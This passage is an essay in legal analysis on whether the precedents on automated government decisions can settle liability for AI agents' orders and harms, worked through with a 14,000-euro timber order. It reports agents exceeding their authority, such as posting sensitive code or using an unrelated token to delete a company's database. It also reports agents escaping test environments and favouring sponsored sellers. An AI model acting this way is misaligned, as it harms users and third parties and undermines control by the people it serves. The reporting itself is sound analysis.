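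None of these clauses binds the tenant. PYMNTS quotes Frankfurt Kurnit's view that they "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may look closely at disclaimers by a firm that controlled the agent in practice. The EU directive also bars manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to injured people by contract. The traveller, however, accepted the app's terms. If those terms make him responsible for every purchase, he has to rely on consumer law against unfair terms, and it is rarely worth suing over 140 euros.

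Insurance moves the loss again. If the landlord's policy has an excess of 1,000 euros, the insurer pays 5,000 and normally takes over the landlord's claim against the app company, up to the same limit of 2,400. The tenant gets her money sooner and from someone who can pay. Insurance can also make firms more careful if insurers charge more to cover an agent without a minimum temperature or a proper log.

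But an insurer needs data on how often something goes wrong, and one faulty model can cause thousands of claims in the same week. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from American general business policies. A landlord whose policy excluded harm caused by its agent would have to pay the 6,000 euros itself. If it couldn't pay, the tenant would have to claim from the app company or the developer, and would have to prove a defect after all.

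## Does the comparison with government decisions hold for AI agents?

The argument for applying government precedents to AI agents has four premises:

1. The law attributes machine-made decisions to people or institutions without treating the machine as their author.
2. This is acceptable because certain conditions hold. Somebody authorised the process beforehand, the task has limits, the recipient knows who issued the decision, the issuer keeps control, a record exists, and there is a way to correct mistakes.
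3. AI agents resemble automated government decisions in the respects that matter.
4. Firms and private people can meet the same conditions.

If all four are true, a firm's agent can place orders in the firm's name for much the same reasons a tax office's computer can issue fines. This four-part version is a reconstruction. Writers who compare AI agents with public administration defend or attack parts of it, and several of them are discussing something other than contracts.

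### Attribution without a machine as author

British, Austrian, Australian and German law all attribute a computer's decision to an officer, a minister or an institution, not to the computer. Shruti Rajagopalan traces this practice back two thousand years in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace.

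Rajagopalan thinks AI agents reverse this pattern, because they act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in the responsible role. She tests five kinds of liability, including agency law and negligence, and finds that each fails when nobody can identify the agent's developer or deployer. Government precedents don't solve this problem either. German law treats a written decision as void if it does not reveal the issuing authority, and a dealer can likewise ignore an order that can't be traced to anyone, but ignoring an untraceable agent does not help someone it has already harmed.

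One rival view would make the machine itself a party. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that societies can split up, so a legal system could create an "individual" to sanction when an AI system makes contracts. Rajagopalan objects that personhood alone would give claimants a name to sue but no representative, no money to collect and no way to stop the system.

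*Pintarich* is a more awkward counterexample because it comes from government itself. The majority found that no decision had been made about interest, so they attributed the promise about it to nobody. UETA and the UNCITRAL Model Law already attribute a program's actions to a person, so contract lawyers don't need a government precedent to show that an agent's order can be its principal's. The comparison is more useful for matters that contract law barely regulates, such as how much control the principal must keep and what record must exist.

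### What makes attribution acceptable

The argument's conditions do not determine whether the law attributes an act. In *Marano*, after section 103, HMRC had to prove only that the notice was its own. The premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about when attribution is fair.

There is decent evidence for that version. Della Cananea (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards*, compares how legal systems treat automated decisions and finds no fundamental objection to them in any country. The systems differ widely in detail, but he finds that legality, due process, transparency, proportionality and human supervision remain essential constraints.

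Even governments can easily fail to meet these conditions once they use a learned model, as one of his hypothetical cases shows. A city consults the public about its bus routes and feeds the replies into a language model from an outside company, which treats the code as secret. One woman asks the city to keep the stop near her home, but the city adopts the model's plan unchanged and her stop moves 900 metres away. Nobody can tell whether the model took her comment into account. A British court would take the suspicion of unfairness seriously, but she would have little prospect of a remedy in Germany and none in Austria, where the rules on bus routes give her no individual right to sue on.

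In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) distinguishes outsiders' need to understand the reasons for a decision from their need to identify the official or institution responsible for it. Attribution meets only the second need. Marano knew that HMRC had penalised him but could not find out who had chosen the criteria. Caputo wants American federal agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A significant change to the model would require a new procedure. His proposal is for agencies, but a firm could borrow the idea and let its agent's mandate lapse whenever the supplier replaces the model.

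The list also seems to omit responsiveness to penalties. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that a bureaucracy works because its officials respond to penalties. Officials value their rank, income and freedom, so an institution can hold them to its rules. AI systems have nothing comparable at stake. Schmitz and Bryson would treat AI as part of an institution's structure, like its hierarchy and procedures, and keep clear lines of human accountability around it. If responsibility disappears, they blame the way people designed the institution and its technology.

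This suggests adding that somebody must be answerable for the system, which Finland's rules require and section 103 does not.

### Statute, consent and reliance

The tax office can fine the baker without her consent because a statute gives it that power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the lawfulness of such coercion depend on reasons, transparency, participation and review. A timber dealer needs few of these safeguards from a customer's AI agent, because he can decline the order.

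Still, public power and an agent's power may have the same structure. An article from the Federalist Society, an American network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, uses private agency law to explain public power and treats Congress as the agent of the people. On this view, a statute resembles a mandate, and a public authority that exceeds its statute resembles an agent that exceeds its instructions.

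The two cases are similar, but the limits protect different people. A statutory maximum protects the baker, who can look it up and challenge a higher fine. A spending limit protects the principal, and the seller usually cannot see it. When a machine exceeds its limit, the person fined wants the act cancelled, whereas the seller who received an order wants it upheld. This contrast is an inference from the rules on each side, not an established doctrine.

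Austria lets people cancel an automated decision within two weeks without giving a reason. If a firm could do the same with its agent's orders, it could cancel whenever the price fell, and few dealers would accept such orders. The closer public parallel is a decision that grants something the recipient then relies on, as Pintarich did when he borrowed money. German law protects such reliance when it deserves protection, but the Australian tax office was able to disown its letter to him. A legislature that wanted people to trade with AI agents would have to follow the German example.

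### Fixed rules and open-ended tasks

German law generally does not allow discretionary decisions to be fully automated, Finland requires people to write the rules in advance, and the Court of Appeal said in *Marano* that section 103 is not meant to authorise the use of AI. People use agents largely for the choices that these laws exclude. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in regulation more generally, which tends to assume that systems are static and affect the world only through a human user.

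A program that applies a fixed table of fines cannot impose a higher one, but an AI agent can exceed its instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 286 test tasks built from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

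The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference. Overstepping was more common under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent).

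The tasks imitate situations in which agents had already failed, so these figures do not show that one purchase in five goes wrong. The researchers also deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible, so the results show only that instructions alone are a weak limit. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. Asking may have helped, or more cautious agents may have been more likely to ask.

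Perhaps AI agents are better compared to officials who have discretion than to the computer that prints fines. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, starts from the problem that expert agencies know more than the legislature and may drift from their purpose. In response, American law requires a guiding principle for the delegation, reserves some questions, and demands reasons and a record that courts can review. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI systems that help to govern AI. For example, an AI might work out when a company should run full safety tests, while an accountable human keeps the final decision. He adds that in many areas administrative law does not fit the problems of AI governance.

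Caputo's limits apply fairly well to purchases, though he doesn't discuss them. A firm could tell its agent to keep two weeks' stock at ordinary market prices, and leave new suppliers and long contracts to its staff. The duty to give reasons is harder to apply, because American agencies must give their true reasons, not justifications they thought of later, and a model's written reasoning often omits what influenced it. Caputo hopes that research into how models work will eventually give better guarantees than human agencies do, which is possible but doesn't help a firm with a dispute today.

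This reply also changes the argument, which now relies on the law on delegating to people instead of the cases on automated fines and notices.

### One state and several companies

A state is permanent and normally solvent, so the baker can sue the same defendant next year even if someone else runs the tax office by then. An AI agent may involve a model developer, a hosting company, an app company and a user. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues think this arrangement breaks agency law's assumption that one principal controls one agent. The user cannot see or change the model's training, the app company's instructions or the safety filters, and usually has no contract with most of these companies.

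The companies may also have interests of their own. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450, and pays the higher price because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty. A firm that writes software for a tax office normally has no such interest in whom the office fines, but a contractor paid per fine would.

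However, the state's unity is partly created by law. The Niskanen Center's *The First Two Eras of Administrative Procedure* describes how early American officers were personally liable for acts beyond their authority, so an officer who collected a tax without a valid law committed a trespass. Today the state usually pays. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) also warns that relying on outside vendors and standardised tools reduces governments' effective control. A legislature could therefore make one party answerable for each AI agent, much as states gradually took over liability for their officers.

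Rajagopalan would do this with rules borrowed from aircraft, ships, drones and lorries. Her scheme covers registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the system's lifetime and the power to suspend it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, with software that checks each act in real time against machine-readable legal terms. They argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

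That point is strong for chains of agents from different companies but overstated for a simple purchase, where a signed mandate names the principal and contract law settles the remaining questions. A compulsory registry would also burden a traveller who wants a hotel room for one night. The registry makes more sense for agents that can do serious damage.

### Conduct that nobody can annul

The precedents on automated decisions deal with acts that have legal effect, such as fines and permits, which a court can annul. Much of what AI agents do is plain conduct, to which annulment does not apply. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's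 main database.

Other agents have harmed people outside the firms that used them. Yao discusses one that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of their test environments and hacked other companies. Stan found no clear answer in the law on who is liable.

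The same distinction between legal acts and conduct exists in government. The dark traffic light in Nuremberg, for example, gave nobody an order. So for deletions, attacks and hacking by AI agents, the relevant public precedents are those on compensation, under which victims often get nothing unless somebody was at fault.

Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who sets only the goal is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so Yao would hold the companies that left the agent unconstrained responsible for a harmful method. This seems fair to a private user who typed one sentence, but it would let a town escape responsibility by giving its contractor vague instructions. Public law is right to be stricter with public bodies, and a large firm that sends agents to deal with strangers looks more like the town than the private user.

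### Can private parties meet the conditions?

A firm can sign a mandate, set a limit, seal its orders and keep a log. Controlling the agent is harder, because the firm can test it and switch it off but usually cannot change the model. Correcting what the agent has done is harder still. The records in Google's payment protocol can show what each participant in a disputed transaction saw, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that they do not help when the agent buys something the user did not approve. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, which resembles the Austrian right to object, but the EU rule does not cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates.

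The main objection to the comparison is that software does not respond to penalties. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Kolt (2026) discusses incentives and monitoring among the limits of agency law for AI agents. Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, holds that nothing should run a business unless the law can impose duties on it and hold it accountable.

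This objection is weaker than it seems, because the threat of dismissal had no effect on the tax office's computer either, and the people around it provided the accountability. Technical limits can also be firmer than threats. Desai (2026) stresses that an agent can act only through the interfaces that other software offers it. A human buyer who could lose his job might still overspend, but a payment system that rejects anything above 10,000 euros makes no exceptions. Such limits work for amounts, dates and approved suppliers, but poorly for instructions that need judgement, such as "don't buy from anyone dodgy".

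A firm can also require the agent to ask before acting. Yao would require confirmation before any step that is irreversible, affects third parties or has serious financial or legal consequences. Users seem to want agents to ask more often than they do. Among the failures that users described in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 276 involved an agent that took a consequential step without asking, and 81 an agent that asked when it should have gone ahead. Another 498 involved an agent that expanded its task. But a manager who gets 80 requests a day will soon approve them as carelessly as the official with 80 drafts.

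The larger difficulty is that private parties can meet the conditions but mostly don't have to. An Austrian authority must test its system and sample the results. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, an American agency that uses a language model to write rules must explain how it chose the model, prompted it and checked its output. A furniture maker whose agent orders timber doesn't have to give anyone such an explanation. It has reason to be careful because its own money is at stake, but less reason when the losses fall on others. A traveller also has reason to be careful but cannot test a model, so the conditions are realistic for him only if the company that sells the agent meets them.

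### An order for 14,000 euros

A furniture maker lets an AI agent buy timber, and its purchasing manager types in a limit of 10,000 euros per order. A dealer's website offers free delivery above 12,000 euros. The agent orders seven cubic metres of oak at 2,000 euros each, for 14,000 euros. The order carries the firm's valid seal, and the dealer doesn't know about the limit. The firm could have adjusted or stopped the agent at any time, but it had not set a cap in its payment system.

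The officer test is whether a responsible person authorised the act. In *Rogers and Shaw*, the tribunal accepted notices selected by a computer, because officers had set the criteria. Here the manager's criteria exclude the order, so on this test the order is not the firm's. The dealer cannot claim even 10,000 euros, because nobody ordered five cubic metres.

The institution test, as in *Marano*, requires only that the order came from the firm, so the firm is its author for the full 14,000 euros. In public law, if a tax office's computer imposed a fine of 14,000 euros where the statute allowed 10,000, the fine would be the office's act, but the taxpayer could still challenge it as unlawful. The firm cannot challenge its order in the same way, because a private limit does not make the order unlawful.

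Under Austria's 1987 ruling, the order is the firm's because the firm could exert determining influence over the process. On the stricter reading, every result must follow from something the authority decided. The order would then not be the firm's, because the manager had decided the opposite.

If instead only the app company could adjust or stop the agent, the firm would lack determining influence even on the looser reading, and the dealer would have no order because of an arrangement he could not see. In Austria, refusing attribution protects a citizen from a decision that the authority did not control, but in a sale the same rule would reward a firm for giving up control of its agent.

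The results differ again under contract law. As with the bearings, if the agent is treated as a mere tool, its order binds the firm unless the dealer knew or should have known that something was wrong. If agency law is applied by analogy, the result depends on whether the firm gave the dealer reason to expect such orders, for instance by paying for similar ones before.

The table compares these results on the assumption that an order which counts as the firm's own also binds the firm. The first three rows are extrapolated from rulings on official decisions, not purchases.

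| Test | Dealer did not know the limit | Dealer had seen the limit in a mandate | Limit unknown, and only the app company could adjust or stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Firm owes nothing | Firm owes nothing | Firm owes nothing |
| Institution | Firm owes 14,000 euros | Firm owes 14,000 euros | Firm owes 14,000 euros |
| Determining influence (1987 wording) | Firm owes 14,000 euros | Firm owes 14,000 euros | Firm owes nothing |
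| Contract law, agent as a tool | Firm owes 14,000 euros | Firm probably owes nothing | Firm owes 14,000 euros |
| Contract law, agency by analogy | Depends on what the firm led the dealer to believe | Firm owes nothing | Depends on what the firm led the dealer to believe |

What the dealer knew matters only under the contract rules. It is irrelevant under the public tests because a fine does not depend on what the recipient believed about the tax office's powers. An innocent dealer therefore goes unpaid under the officer test, while under the institution test a dealer can collect payment for an order he knew the agent had no permission to place.

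Article 8 of the Model Law may not help the firm against the dealer who knew of the limit, because it covers only actions that the firm could not reasonably have expected. Writing about liability for harm, Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the same. If a court applied this reasoning to article 8, the firm could hardly ever rely on it. Agency law gives the better answer, because a dealer who has read the limit cannot reasonably believe that the agent has authority to exceed it.

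Whoever wins, the firm may want to recover its loss from someone else. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human agent who has permission to spend 100 dollars and spends 150. If the extra spending exceeds his authority, he owes the difference. A human buyer at the furniture maker might owe 4,000 euros on that reasoning, but software cannot pay. Suppose the firm has to accept the oak and sells the surplus two cubic metres for 3,400 euros. It has still lost 600 euros, and the app company is the only other party that could bear that loss.

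Determining influence is a poor test against the dealer but a sensible one between the firm and the app company, since both can know who controlled what. This use of the Austrian idea is a suggestion, and their contract may provide otherwise. If only the app company could have set a hard cap, it should pay the 600 euros. If the app offered a cap and the manager left it off, the firm should bear the loss.
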